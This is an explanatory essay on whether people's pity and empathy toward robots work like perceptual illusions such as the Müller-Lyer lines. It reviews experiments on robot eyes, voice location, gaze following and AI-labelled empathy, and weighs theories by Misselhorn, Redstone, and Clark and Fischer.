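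If a robot looked hurt in the same sense that one Müller-Lyer line looks longer than the other, the two cases would be a good parallel. But the evidence that people see emotion this way is incomplete even for human faces. Butterfill concludes that probably nobody is yet in a position to know whether people ever perceive another's mental states. The claim that people see emotion in robots is therefore also a hypothesis, and it depends on this unsettled question about how people perceive each other.

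### What a pair of eyes adds

Robot designers can add or remove cues one at a time, which is hard with people. Jari Hietanen, Samuli Linnunsalo and Dennis Küster did this with eyes in a study published in *Consciousness and Cognition*. Dolan (2026) reports in *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* that they used an image generator to make 48 realistic pictures of humanoid robots, and produced each robot both with and without eyes. Some robots had the proportions of a child and others of an adult, and some had a screen for a face. In the first experiment, 200 people each looked at 24 pictures and answered four questions about each robot on a scale from one to nine. The questions covered *agency*, such as whether the robot could control itself, and *experience*, such as whether it could feel fear.

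Robots with eyes received higher ratings for both. Eyes raised the ratings of childlike robots more than those of adult ones, and robots with screens for faces scored slightly higher than those with moulded faces.

These ratings are verbal reports of the kind Butterfill distrusts, given as numbers. They also concern what a robot can feel rather than what it seems to be feeling. A person may rate a robot as capable of fear while looking at a picture in which it appears calm.

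The second experiment used an implicit association test, in which people sort pictures and words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. If they are quicker when robots with eyes share a key with words like "emotional" than with words like "unfeeling", researchers infer that pairing eyes with emotion comes to mind more easily. Fifty-one people did a version with words about agency, and 49 did one with words about experience. Both groups associated eyes with more of a mind. Tampere University's *Eyes affect our perception of a humanoid robot’s mind* (2025) interprets this as a sign that eyes increase the perception of mind at an early, preconscious stage of processing.

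That claim is stronger than the test supports. The objection to verbal reports does not apply to these results, because people cannot easily fake their reaction times. But a quick association may come from memory as easily as from vision. Most people would link snow with "cold" faster than with "hot", but that does not mean they see the temperature of snow in a photograph. Eyes may make a robot look as if it has a mind, or they may remind people of creatures that have one. The test also used only still images, and Linnunsalo says that the results may not apply to robots that move and speak.

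### Where the voice comes from

Many robots have their loudspeaker in the chest or abdomen, but a person facing such a robot may hear its voice coming from its mouth. This is the *ventriloquist effect*, in which a sound seems to come from something visible that moves in time with it. Television viewers experience it when an actor's voice seems to come from the actor's lips rather than from the loudspeakers at the edge of the screen or behind it.

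David Alais and David Burr argued in 2004 that the effect results from a nearly optimal way of combining two uncertain estimates. The eyes and the ears each provide an estimate of where an event took place, and the brain gives more weight to the more reliable one:

heard position = (*r*₁ × seen position + *r*₂ × position by ear) ÷ (*r*₁ + *r*₂)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of sight and hearing, each equal to one divided by the variance of that sense's estimates. Suppose a robot's mouth is 40 cm above its loudspeaker, and a listener's estimates of position vary three times as widely by ear as by eye. The variance by ear is then nine times as large, so sight receives nine times the weight, and the voice seems to come from 36 cm above the loudspeaker, 4 cm below the mouth. The formula also predicts that the effect reverses when vision is poor. Alais and Burr confirmed this by heavily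 blurring a visual target, which led the sound to shift the target's apparent position towards the sound.

The brain combines what sight and hearing indicate about a voice's location only if the two seem to have a common cause. A voice that lags well behind the movements of a robot's mouth will seem to come from somewhere else. Seeing the mouth move may also not fully shift where the voice seems to come from, since people in one experiment understood better which object a robot was talking about when its loudspeaker was in its head than when it was in its abdomen.

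Of the steps from a robot's cues to its apparent feelings, hearing its voice come from its face when the loudspeaker is in its chest most resembles the Müller-Lyer illusion. Even an engineer who has just installed the loudspeaker can hear the voice come from the face. But the illusion affects only where the sound seems to come from. A ventriloquist's audience also hears the voice come from the puppet, without believing that the puppet has feelings.

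### How sound changes the movement people see

Sound can also change how far a robot seems to move. In *Sonic Sleight of Hand*, Currie, Giannaccini and Bach (2024) showed people short sequences of images in which the hand of Pepper, a humanoid robot, reached forward or drew back and then vanished. Viewers clicked where they had last seen the tip of its index finger. In the first experiment, the movement lasted about 410 milliseconds. The sound of a motor started with the movement and stopped 100 milliseconds before or after it ended.

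People placed the finger further along its path when the sound lasted longer, although the images were the same. The effect was larger in a second experiment, in which the length of the movement varied. Viewers could not predict where the hand would stop, so their visual estimate was less reliable and the sound influenced their judgement more, which fits the principle behind the ventriloquist effect.

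Mouse clicks have their own biases, such as a drift towards the middle of the screen, so in two further experiments Currie and colleagues instead showed a still picture of the hand after a short blank and asked whether it was in the same place as before. People tended to say it was when the hand was actually further ahead, as if they had seen it continue moving. Longer sounds increased this error.

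These are measurements of position, so the objection to verbal reports does not apply to them. They may include some memory error, since viewers answered after the hand had gone. Currie and colleagues expect the distortion to persist with repetition unless people receive feedback. However, a comparison with the Müller-Lyer lines would require telling viewers about the trick and then testing them again, which the researchers did not do.

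Other research on the same kind of task is mixed on how much knowledge affects these errors. Butterfill cites findings that people misjudge the position of a vanished object in line with a naive idea of momentum, even if they know better physics. Currie and colleagues cite experiments in which people misjudged the position of a person's moving hand, shifting it towards the goal they attributed to that person. Beliefs about what someone is trying to do may therefore influence the error, even though knowledge of mechanics does not seem to correct it. This makes it harder to argue that people's perception of a robot's movements is unaffected by what they think about the robot.

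Such distortions could plausibly help make a robot seem to feel. Currie and colleagues suggest that emotional responses to a robot depend partly on how smooth or jerky its movements look. A motor that keeps whining after a robot has flinched might make the flinch look bigger, and a bigger flinch might look more like pain. Their experiments measured only the apparent position of the hand, however, not whether the robot seemed to feel anything.

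### From perception to judgement

The errors people make about where a voice comes from and how something moves are the closest to perception. In both cases, people misjudge a physical quantity by a measurable amount, and a well-tested principle of how the senses combine explains the direction of the error. Voice location has the stronger case for comparison with the Müller-Lyer lines, because television viewers hear voices coming from the people on screen even when they know the sound comes from the speakers. Perceived movement may be affected by the goals people attribute to whatever is moving.

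The impression that something is alive probably involves both perception and inference. In *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy*, Gao, Baker and colleagues (2024) propose a model with two processes. One searches the whole scene at once for movements that look directed at a goal, using only their visible features. The other selects particular objects and works out what they intend. On this model, the first process could make a robot that turns towards a person look alive, whatever the person believes about it, while the idea that the robot wants something from them would come from the second.

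Attributing emotion is closer to judgement. People may classify a robot's face as smiling or fearful very quickly, and they would usually be right, because designers give robots faces with those shapes. Attributing a feeling to the robot also depends on context, as it did for Heider and Simmel's students, who saw the disc as afraid only after a fight outside the house. The belief that a robot can feel anything at all, which the study of eyes measured, is even further from perception and may be a judgement from the start.

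Learning that a robot feels nothing could therefore change a person's response at one step and not at another. The spider robot in Yang and colleagues' experiment might still look alive, and its legs might still seem to struggle, while the impression of pain faded. If the viewer's pity faded too, it would have depended on the apparent pain; if it remained, the look of a struggling animal may have been enough to sustain it. An experiment that records only how much pity people report cannot separate these possibilities.

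## Whether the response is an illusion, an act of imagination or a reaction to a depiction

People feel something when a robot whimpers, but on a common definition this cannot be empathy if the robot feels nothing. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson hold that one person empathises with another's emotion only if the other feels it, the person believes this, and the belief makes the person feel it too. A robot without feelings has no emotion to share, and someone who knows this lacks the required belief.

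There are at least three possible explanations of how people respond to a robot's simulated emotion. They may imagine that the robot has the feeling, misperceive it as having the feeling, or respond to a character it portrays, as they would with a puppet. Their response closely resembles the Müller-Lyer illusion only if they misperceive the robot.

### Seeing a smile and imagining a feeling

Misselhorn (2009), in *Empathy with Inanimate Objects and the Uncanny Valley*, first argues that an emotional response to someone does not require a belief about what they feel. People often feel sad at the sight of tears before they form any view about what the crying person feels, and children respond to others' feelings before they can form beliefs about them. Seeing an expression of emotion can therefore be enough to cause an emotion. But a robot's display does not literally express anything, and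 nobody can perceive a feeling that is not there. Misselhorn concludes that imagination must also be involved, and calls the combination *imaginative perception*.

The idea comes from Kendall Walton's work on paintings. Someone who looks at Meindert Hobbema's picture of a water mill sees paint on canvas and imagines that looking at it is looking at a mill. By contrast, a child who pretends that a banana is a telephone holds it to one ear and talks into it, but does not see it as a telephone. Misselhorn thinks that empathy with a robot is like looking at the painting because it depends on what the person sees and not on a game of pretending.

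Applied to a doll or robot that smiles, the process has five steps:

1. The viewer sees features that resemble those of a human face.
2. The resemblance triggers the viewer's concept of a human face.
3. The viewer does not apply the concept, and so has no inclination to judge that the face is human.
4. The concept nevertheless changes what the experience is like, so that seeing the robot smile feels somewhat like seeing a person smile.
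5. This experience causes the emotion that a person's smile would cause.

The effect is stronger when the object has more humanlike features, and when those features are more typical and noticeable. A rag doll can therefore arouse empathy with very few humanlike features.

Misselhorn calls this process a kind of imagining, "although not actively done", which makes it more like the Müller-Lyer illusion than the word "imagination" suggests. A person can decide to stop imagining a holiday, but cannot simply decide to stop a robot's face from bringing a human face to mind.

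The response differs from an illusion mainly in the fourth step. On Misselhorn's account, the concept changes how the experience feels but not its content, so the viewer still sees a robot and misperceives nothing. Someone looking at the Müller-Lyer lines, by contrast, misperceives their lengths.

In *Empathy and Dyspathy with Androids*, Misselhorn briefly considers the view that the response rests on an illusion. Misselhorn objects that such an illusion would make people accept the android, a humanlike robot, as a real human being, and that the experience is not like that. This is a good objection to the idea that robots fool people, but it does not apply to an illusion that people see through, since a robot could look sad to someone who never believes it is sad.

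Misselhorn's account also requires concepts to have a feel of their own. Many philosophers deny this, including Jerry Fodor, who regarded concepts as abstract symbols in a "language of thought". Misselhorn cites evidence that some of the same brain regions are active when people recognise, name and imagine an object, but does not defend the underlying theory in detail. If concepts have no feel, it is unclear how a concept that the viewer never applies could make a robot's smile feel like a person's.

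### Why very humanlike robots can seem eerie

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people respond more warmly to robots as they become more humanlike, until the robots look very nearly human and the response suddenly turns to revulsion. It recovers only when a robot is almost indistinguishable from a person. Mori called this dip the *uncanny valley*, and thought that movement made it deeper. In *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman define the effect more simply as a negative emotional reaction to human-looking artificial entities. The makers of *Shrek* ran into the same effect and made Princess Fiona look less human because, one of them said, "she was beginning to look too real".

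Misselhorn explains the uncanny valley as a failure of imaginative perception. A very humanlike robot triggers the concept of a human so strongly that the viewer is about to apply it. The attempt fails because the viewer does not accept that the robot is human, and the concept switches off. But the viewer is still looking at the robot, so its features trigger the concept again. Misselhorn compares this rapid alternation to a radio that keeps losing a station to interference.

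Alternation alone would not make a robot eerie, since a Necker cube also switches back and forth and nobody finds it frightening. Misselhorn therefore adds that seeing a human being involves a distinctive feeling that something is alive. Each time the concept fails, this feeling stops abruptly, and what seemed alive a moment earlier looks cold and dead.

Researchers could test this explanation. When people look at an ambiguous figure, the path their eyes follow changes as their interpretation changes. If viewers of an android keep switching between seeing it as "human" and "not human", their eye movements should be unusually disordered.

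The evidence for the uncanny valley is mixed, partly because Mori never tested the idea. Karl MacDorman showed people 14 videos of robots and found no single level of human likeness at which the robots became eerie. David Hanson, a roboticist, showed people 11 still pictures in which a robot gradually turned into a human, then made a second, more attractive series by adding the face of a doll like Barbie's partner Ken. Only the first series produced a valley. Hanson concluded that good design can make any degree of realism appealing. Misselhorn replies that the second series jumped straight from a doll to something very humanlike, and so skipped the stage at which the valley should appear.

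Later experiments support part of Misselhorn's explanation. *Understanding the Uncanny* (2016), a doctoral thesis at Tufts University, reports that people disliked androids that were hard to classify, which fits the idea that the discomfort arises when the concept of a human almost applies. But people also disliked robots with one conspicuously odd feature, such as a highly humanlike head. It is less clear that viewers come close to classifying such a robot as human. The head alone might trigger the concept while the body rules it out, or a mismatch between parts might be unpleasant for some other reason.

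### A mistake of perception

Josh Redstone, a researcher in philosophy and cognitive science, agrees with Misselhorn about the puzzle but not the solution. In 2014 Redstone argued that a perceptual illusion would explain people's responses to robots more clearly and simply than a special interplay of perception and imagination. In 2017 Redstone modified Misselhorn's account, allowing that it captures something true. On the modified account, people can misperceive a robot as being alive, having emotions or thinking, and their emotional responses are analogous to perceptual illusions.

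On this view, when a robot whimpers and curls up, its sounds and movements affect the viewer much as a hurt animal's would. The robot looks hurt, and the viewer pities it because it looks that way. It can still look hurt to a viewer who knows that it feels no pain. Unlike Misselhorn's account, this one does not require concepts that have a feel or an act of imagining that nobody performs.

Redstone concludes that such responses are not genuine empathy. Misselhorn had revised the definition so that people could empathise with an emotion they merely imagine. If empathy requires the other to really have the emotion, a person who feels for a robot has only something resembling empathy. This part of the dispute is mostly about the word "empathy", because either philosopher could adopt the other's definition and still explain the pity in the same way. They disagree more substantively about whether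 the robot looks as if it has a feeling, or whether seeing it merely feels like seeing someone who has one.

Redstone's position is simpler, but it depends on whether people can perceive emotions even in one another, which Butterfill leaves open. The experiments with darts strengthen the case for an illusion of life. A robot might therefore look alive in the sense Redstone needs, while people infer or imagine that it is in pain.

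Redstone had addressed the uncanny valley earlier, in a philosophy master's thesis described in Carleton University's profile *Josh Redstone*. In the thesis, Redstone treats eeriness as anxiety caused by uncertainty about what kind of thing the robot is, and links it to a misfiring of people's abilities to understand and share feelings. In the 2017 work, Redstone considers whether misperception can help explain the valley.

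Misselhorn also attributes eeriness to difficulty in classifying the robot, but holds that this difficulty arises below the level of conscious judgement. A visitor to a robotics laboratory may have no doubt that an android is a machine and still find it eerie. If the anxiety came from conscious uncertainty, a label reading "robot" should remove it. Redstone's explanation therefore works better if the uncertainty persists in perception even when the person knows the android is a machine.

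People who know that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal still consistently see them as unequal, and the experience is not unpleasant. A conflict between appearance and belief is therefore not enough to produce the eeriness of the uncanny valley. An account that treats the response as an illusion has to add something about humans or living things in particular, as Misselhorn does.

### Responding to a character

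Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, start from behaviour that looks inconsistent. In one recording, a wheeled robot called Smooth offers drinks to three Danish adults. One of them, called Beth in the paper, takes a glass, and when the robot says "Cheers!" she raises it and answers "Cheers". She then tilts her head towards her companions and speaks to them in Danish, although the robot has spoken English. Doing this in front of a person would be rude. Beth treats the robot as a guest and then as an object, and does not seem confused.

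Clark and Fischer explain this by treating the robot as a *depiction*, which represents something by resembling it. They distinguish three things a person can have in mind when looking at one. For Michelangelo's *David*, these are a block of Carrara marble, a statue of a man, and the biblical David preparing to fight Goliath. For Honda's humanoid robot Asimo, they are a metal and plastic machine, a figure with a head and limbs, and a character called Asimo who likes to kick footballs. People use the figure as a guide to imagining the character, and can instantly shift their attention between the two.

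A robot differs from a statue or a film in where the imagined events take place. Someone watching *Hamlet* imagines being an unseen observer in medieval Denmark. Someone playing football with Asimo imagines that the character is in the same room. The ball Asimo kicks is real. Clark and Fischer therefore group robots with hand puppets and ventriloquists' dummies, which people can hold a conversation with.

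In a 2012 study, 90 children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with a robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60 per cent said it had feelings, but 89 per cent said a person could sell it. Clark and Fischer explain these seemingly muddled answers by pointing out that "Robovie" can refer either to a character, who may have feelings, or to a machine, which has an owner. But some participants may have believed that the machine itself had feelings, and 38 per cent would not say whether Robovie was alive.

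The depiction account also explains why people differ in how they treat the same robot. When Sony's robot dog Aibo opened a conversation with "How are you?", some people returned the greeting, while one paused for two seconds and told it to go straight. In the Robovie study, 97 per cent of people replied to the robot's greeting, compared with 78 per cent in the lobby of a Danish concert hall and 40 per cent for a robotic wheelchair in a laboratory. Clark and Fischer infer that responses to robots cannot all be automatic, since some people are unwilling to play along.

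The inference is sound for greetings, which people can choose to withhold, but it does not extend easily to pity. A person who refuses to say hello to a robot may still wince when someone hits it. Clark and Fischer base their claim about pity on an experiment in which people watched a video of someone either stroking Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur, or choking it and banging its head on a table. Viewers of the violent video were more physically aroused, and reported more pity for Pleo and more anger at its attacker. Clark and Fischer reason that people feel pity only for sentient beings, never for inert objects, so the viewers must have pitied the character the toy depicts. But someone who misperceived the toy as suffering would also feel pity, and would feel it for the toy itself. The experiment is therefore consistent with the depiction account but does not favour it over Redstone's.

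Christoph Bartneck, a computer scientist, criticizes the theory more generally in *The Dorian Gray Refutation* (2023), a commentary printed with the article. He says that no experiment has yet shown the theory to do better than its rivals, and that it contains so many loosely related concepts that it would be hard to test as a whole.

### Illusions as stagecraft

Clark and Fischer do not deny that robots cause perceptual illusions. In their reply to commentators, *On depicting social agents* (2023), they describe such an illusion as an experience that people feel is true although they know it is not. They refer to Tamar Gendler's work on *alief*, her term for an automatic, habitual response that can conflict with belief. Their examples include fake blood, dubbed voices and the ventriloquist effect.

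In their view, however, these illusions help people become immersed in a scene, as stage scenery does. They list the illusions alongside other devices, such as hiding a robot's machinery, disguising its camera as an eye and exaggerating its proportions. People become immersed even though some of these devices make the depiction less realistic. The sadness belongs to the character the robot depicts, just as Hamlet's unhappiness belongs to Hamlet and not to the actor. A person may therefore be wrong about where a robot's voice comes from without being wrong about its sadness.

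Clark and Fischer also accept a point from the communication researcher Byron Reeves, that some responses to media do not depend on thinking about what is real and what is depicted. When the camera flies over a mountain ridge in an IMAX film, viewers feel their stomachs rise. Clark and Fischer say that people's experience with robots seems real partly because of such natural responses. This makes their account more plausible, but also harder to distinguish from Redstone's. If a robot's cry can upset people as directly as the film affects viewers, they may not need to imagine a character to feel the first pang of pity.

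The comparison with fiction has another limit. Schmetkamp (2020), in *Understanding A.I.*, agrees that robots and fictional characters both represent emotions they do not have, and that people can still take up their perspectives. But a care robot can insist that a patient take a medicine, while a character in a novel cannot even object to how readers interpret it. A robot also perceives and responds to its surroundings, even if it has no experiences, so people who deal with one imagine only part of what they respond to.

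### Whether the pity moves people to act

Emotions about fiction usually have little effect on what people do. A frightened viewer of *The Shining* may tense up but does not run out of the cinema, and people do not try to console a stone statue of a grieving angel. In *Fictional emotions and emotional reactions to social robots as depictions of social agents*, Blatter and Weber-Guskar (2023) argue that emotional responses to robots should affect what people do just as little if they are responses to depicted characters, but that they often affect it more.

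Clark and Fischer imagine a case in which Amy sees a forklift truck injure a man called Ben, rushes to help and calls an ambulance. If the truck hit the robot Asimo instead, they say, she would take her time and contact its owner. Blatter and Weber-Guskar reply that this is a guess about behaviour, not an observation. They cite studies of people who refrained from hitting robots, switching them off or destroying them, soldiers who risked their lives to save the robots they worked with, and the military funerals mentioned earlier. They suggest that a person in Amy's position might feel an urge to help Asimo that no painting or film would arouse, even if she then called a technician.

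Clark and Fischer answer that an emotion is real whatever its source, and that emotions about fiction sometimes lead to action. Clark reports shouting "Watch out!" at characters in crime films on television. People can also suppress such reactions, as theatre audiences do when Hamlet stabs Polonius. Clark and Fischer conclude that the depiction account predicts the pleasure owners take in their robot dogs.

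This answer shows that the line between fictional and ordinary emotion is less sharp than the objection implies, but it does not explain the soldiers' behavior. Shouting at a television is safe, whereas a soldier who enters a dangerous area to recover a machine may be killed. Their behavior is not decisive evidence for an illusion either, since a bomb-disposal robot is useful and expensive, and shared danger may explain their attachment to it.

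Clark and Fischer can explain the milder cases more easily. Many people would hesitate to cut the eyes out of a photograph of their mother, even though they know it is paper, so a depiction can give people a strong reason not to do something. A theatre audience cannot save Ophelia without wrecking the play, but a person can easily pick up a robot that has fallen over. People may act more often for robots because the robots are within reach, not because the pity is of a different kind.

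Blatter and Weber-Guskar want to keep the depiction account and suggest two ways to repair it. People may distinguish the machine from the character in thought but not in their emotions, especially when the robot is physically present. Several studies have found that people feel more empathy or trust towards robots in the same room than towards simulated or remote ones. Alternatively, damage to something that looks like a body part may upset people even if they have no character in mind.

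Both repairs bring the account closer to treating the response as an illusion. If people's emotions don't reflect a distinction that they easily draw in thought, then the emotions persist despite what people believe, and this persistence is what prompted the comparison with the Müller-Lyer lines. If the sight of a broken limb is enough to cause the response, the character no longer explains it.

### Four points of difference

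The three accounts differ on four questions. Redstone's answers to the last three questions follow from the analogy with visual illusions, and a supporter of the analogy could qualify them.

| | Imaginative perception (Misselhorn) | Perceptual illusion (Redstone) | Depiction (Clark and Fischer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person misperceive anything? | No. The person sees a robot, but seeing it feels somewhat like seeing a human | Yes. The robot seems to be alive, to feel or to think | Only details, such as where the voice comes from |
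| Can the person stop at will? | Not directly, because the robot's features trigger the concept | No, except by looking away or covering the ears | Often. A person can decline to play along, though some reactions are automatic |
| What breaks the effect? | Too few humanlike features, or so many that the concept of a human almost applies | A change in the cues, but not knowledge alone | A mishap that draws attention to the machine, or a loss of interest in the character |
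| Does the response motivate action? | What the person imagines does not, but the resulting emotion may lead to compassion | It could, as pity for a person does | Usually less than pity for a person, but it can lead to real behaviour |

Misselhorn's answer about action is the least settled. In *Empathy and Dyspathy with Androids*, Misselhorn says that an imagined state, unlike its real counterpart, "remains inert with respect to action". Here the inert state is the concept of a human, which the viewer entertains without applying it to the android. The emotion that follows may still be ordinary, since Misselhorn also says that a person can respond compassionately to an android. If so, the soldiers are no special problem for this account.

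### Observations that could separate the accounts

To test whether the response depends on playing along with the robot, researchers could randomly assign participants either to talk to it as they would to a pet or to treat it as equipment. The robot would then cry out as if hurt while sensors recorded each person's heart rate and sweating. If people pity only a character, those who treated the robot as equipment should react much less. If the cry causes an illusion or triggers a human concept, both groups should react. The researchers would have to check that both groups looked at and listened to the robot equally, since people who treat a robot as equipment may look at its face less.

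A staged breakdown would test what ends the response. Clark and Fischer agree with several commentators that people stay immersed in an imagined scene until something that does not fit, such as an actor forgetting a line, draws their attention to the actor or machine. If a panel fell off a whimpering robot and exposed its motors while its face and voice continued, the depiction account predicts that pity would drop, at least for a moment. On the illusion account, pity should last as long as the face and voice do, just as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal after someone tears a corner off the page. The test would not work with everyone, because people can treat a flaw as part of the character. The robot Kismet's eyes, ears and lips hang from a bare metal frame, which one child who met it took for hair.

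A comparison with a puppet would help assess Blatter and Weber-Guskar's objection. Two groups could watch the same mechanical animal fall over and struggle, one with a puppeteer in plain view and the other with the animal apparently moving on its own. Both groups would have the same opportunity to reach it and help. If both helped equally often, the urge to help a robot would be no stronger than the urge a depiction can produce. If people helped the apparently independent robot much more often, something beyond depiction would probably be contributing to the difference. It might be a half-belief that a machine acting on its own could feel something, so the experimenters would need to measure that belief as well.

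Misselhorn's and Redstone's accounts are the hardest to tell apart, because both imply that the response is involuntary and can persist when viewers know the robot feels nothing. On Redstone's account the robot looks hurt, whereas on Misselhorn's it only feels to the viewer like something hurt. Viewers' own descriptions are unlikely to settle which is right. A better test might use Butterfill's idea that perceiving an emotion involves expecting certain movements. If a robot that cries out looks hurt, viewers might judge its arm to be further in the direction of a flinch than it is, even while they are sure that it feels nothing. That result would favour Redstone's account, but not conclusively, because the robot's features could also trigger a concept that leads viewers to expect a flinch.

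## Experiments that change the belief and keep the machine the same

A test of impenetrability compares the reactions of people who hold different beliefs about the same robot. Comparing reactions to a robot with reactions to a person would not work, because the cues would change along with the belief.

Suppose that people watch a robot whimper and rate their pity from 0 to 10. One group believes that the robot can feel pain, and another believes that it cannot. A third group watches the robot sitting still, which shows how much pity people report without any emotional display. The share of the response that persists is then:

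share that persists = (pity if the robot feels nothing − pity for the still robot) ÷ (pity if the robot feels pain − pity for the still robot)

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Outcome | Still robot | Whimpering robot, believed to feel pain | Whimpering robot, believed to feel nothing | Share that persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full persistence | 1 | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| Partial persistence | 1 | 7 | 4 | 50% |
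| No persistence | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0% |

Pity would be impenetrable to belief only if it persisted in full. The still robot is needed as a comparison because people may report a little pity whatever they see. Without that comparison, the 1 in the last row would look as if a seventh of the original response had survived, even though the whimper had no effect on people who believed the robot felt nothing.

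Experiments seldom change whether people believe a robot is in pain, because it is hard to convince adults that one is. Researchers more often tell one group that a person is controlling the machine. That group then believes there is a mind behind the robot's behaviour, but not that the robot has one.

Researchers also need to know what participants believed beforehand. Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, points out that few studies explicitly ask whether people think a robot's mental states are real. Some people deny that robots have mental states, some have no view, and some treat those states as part of a story. Someone who treats a robot's pain as part of a story already believes that the robot feels nothing. Telling that person it feels nothing would change neither the belief nor the pity, so the pity would wrongly seem to persist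 despite a change in belief.

Participants who hear both descriptions of the robot can more easily guess the purpose of the experiment, and adjust their answers to suit it, than participants who hear only one. Reaction times are harder to adjust than ratings of pity.

### Following a robot's eyes

When one person glances to the side, others tend to shift their attention the same way. In *I See What You Mean*, Wiese, Wykowska and colleagues (2012) tested whether this depends on believing that the eyes belong to something with a mind. They showed people a photograph of a woman or of a humanoid robot called EDDIE. The eyes looked straight ahead and then, on most trials, moved left or right. The letter F or T appeared on one side, and people pressed a key to identify it. The eyes moved away from the letter as often as towards it, so following them brought no advantage. If people followed them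 anyway, they would respond faster when the eyes had moved towards the letter, and the difference in speed would show how strongly they followed the gaze.

In the first experiment, 24 volunteers read that they would see a human or a robot. In the second, the researchers divided 48 volunteers into two groups and gave each group a different description of the same pictures.

| What participants read | Effect of the woman's eyes | Effect of the robot's eyes |
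|---|---|---|
| A human and a robot | 14 ms | 5 ms |
| A human, and a robot whose eyes a human controls | 14 ms | 15 ms |
| A humanlike mannequin and a robot | 4 ms | 4 ms |

People who thought a human was controlling the robot's eyes followed them as strongly as they followed the woman's. People who took the woman for a mannequin followed her eyes as weakly as the robot's. In the second experiment, about a quarter of the response to the robot's eyes (4 ms out of 15) remained when people did not believe a human was controlling them. *Can the robot “see” what I see?* notes that arrows can also shift attention automatically, so even this remainder may not be a response specifically to a face.

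Each person in the second experiment heard only one account of the robot, and the experimenter did not know the study's purpose, so participants are unlikely to have guessed it. The groups were small, but the pattern appeared again in a third experiment, in which people had to locate the letter instead of identifying it.

In a later study, *Beliefs about the Minds of Others Influence How We Process Sensory Information* (Wykowska, Wiese and colleagues, 2014), 28 volunteers saw only the robot's face while researchers recorded electrical activity from their scalps. Each volunteer completed two sessions on the same day. Before one session they read that the robot was copying a human's eye movements in real time, and before the other that its movements were pre-programmed. When they believed the movements came from a human, they identified the letter 3 ms faster if the robot had looked towards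 it. When they believed the movements were pre-programmed, they were 1 ms slower, a difference that could be due to chance. An early brain response, about a tenth of a second after the letter appeared, followed the same pattern.

None of the gaze following persisted in this experiment, but the effects were tiny. Some of the tests also counted only differences in the predicted direction, which makes statistical significance easier to reach. Participants could easily have guessed the purpose, because the second set of instructions described the source of the eye movements as the only difference between the sessions. They could hardly have faked a brain response that early, but they might have paid more attention to the robot in one session than in the other.

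Wykowska and colleagues conclude that beliefs can influence early sensory processing. Pylyshyn could accept their results, because he allows beliefs to direct attention before early vision begins, and the brain response they recorded is a known sign of attention. Neither study measured how the robot looked to people or what they felt towards it. But together the studies count against the idea that if a response to a robot is fast and involuntary, belief can't affect it.

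It also makes sense for gaze following to depend on belief, because a glance is worth following if somebody has noticed something, and a program that moves a robot's eyes hasn't. Pity for a whimpering robot might depend on belief in the same way, but an experiment on attention cannot show that it does.

### Seeing which way a face is looking

After watching several faces turned to the left, people see other faces as looking further to the right than they are, because their visual system has adapted to the first direction. This error is called an *aftereffect*. In 2009 Christoph Teufel and colleagues used it to test whether beliefs about another person's mind change what people see. *What is social about social perception research?* (Teufel, von dem Hagen and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment and a new version of it.

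Participants first tried on two pairs of mirrored goggles. The wearer could see through only one pair, but from outside the two differed only in frame colour. Participants then watched clips of a man wearing one pair or the other, with his head turned to one side. The researchers worked hard to convince them that the clips were live video from the next room. Afterwards, participants judged whether a second man was looking left, right or straight ahead.

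The aftereffect occurred with both pairs of goggles, but it was stronger when participants believed the man could see. Participants might have guessed that the goggles mattered, but to fake the result they would have had to know about the aftereffect and make larger errors, in the right direction, for one pair than for the other.

In the new version, 53 people knew they were watching recordings. The researchers asked them to keep in mind whether the man had been able to see during filming. The aftereffect was still clear, but it no longer differed significantly between the two pairs of goggles. Participants also pressed a key whenever an asterisk appeared over the man's eyes, and their reaction times provided no clear evidence that they paid more attention to him when he wore one pair than the other.

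This aftereffect is closer to the Müller-Lyer illusion than gaze following is, because it is an error in how something looks. Belief influenced its strength only when people thought they were watching somebody live. However, different experimenters ran the two versions, and Teufel and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on how well an experimenter convinces participants. They are also puzzled that belief made no difference with their recordings, although it had mattered with the still photographs Wiese and colleagues used. They suggest that people may attribute mental states to pictures less consistently than to someone they believe is present.

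A robot's turned head would probably produce an aftereffect too, even in a viewer who believes the robot sees nothing. But the viewer would be right about the direction of the head, which is a physical fact. The comparison with the Müller-Lyer lines holds only if the robot appears to have a feeling it lacks.

### Copying a hand

People tend to make a hand movement slightly faster when they watch another hand make the same movement. In 2006, Clare Press and colleagues found that this tendency was weaker for a robotic hand than for a human one, and that people's beliefs about where the movement came from made no difference. In 2010, however, Roman Liepelt and Marcel Brass showed people a moving gloved hand and found that they copied it more strongly if they believed the glove contained a human hand rather than a wooden one.

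Both studies relied on reaction times, so participants who guessed the purpose could not easily have produced the results. The studies may disagree because of what people could see. A glove hides the hand, which leaves more room for belief to influence the response. This would fit predictive processing, in which a belief counts for more when sensory evidence is less clear. A robot with visible motors might then leave less room for belief than one covered in fur. Copying a movement is different from perceiving the hand or having a feeling about it, so neither result applies directly to pity.

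### The same words with a different label

Because a chatbot expresses emotion in words, researchers can keep the words the same and change the stated author. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies that did this, with 6,282 people. Participants described emotional situations, language models wrote sympathetic replies, and the researchers attributed some replies to a human and others to an AI. Participants rated the replies attributed to a human as more empathic and supportive, and those replies left them with more positive and fewer negative emotions. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about the person.

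In one of these studies, 725 people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds while an AI or another participant supposedly wrote a reply. Labelling the reply as AI or human changed their ratings of its empathy by about a third of a standard deviation. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with a different language model and 272 people, and found a slightly larger effect, almost half a standard deviation. Replies labelled as AI still scored more than 8 out of 10 for empathy, compared with about 9 for those labelled as human.

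Most of the response therefore seems to persist, but the study had no cold reply as a baseline. The AI label removed only about a tenth of the effect of the sympathetic words if a cold reply would have scored 2, but a third or more if polite participants would have given even a cold reply a 7.

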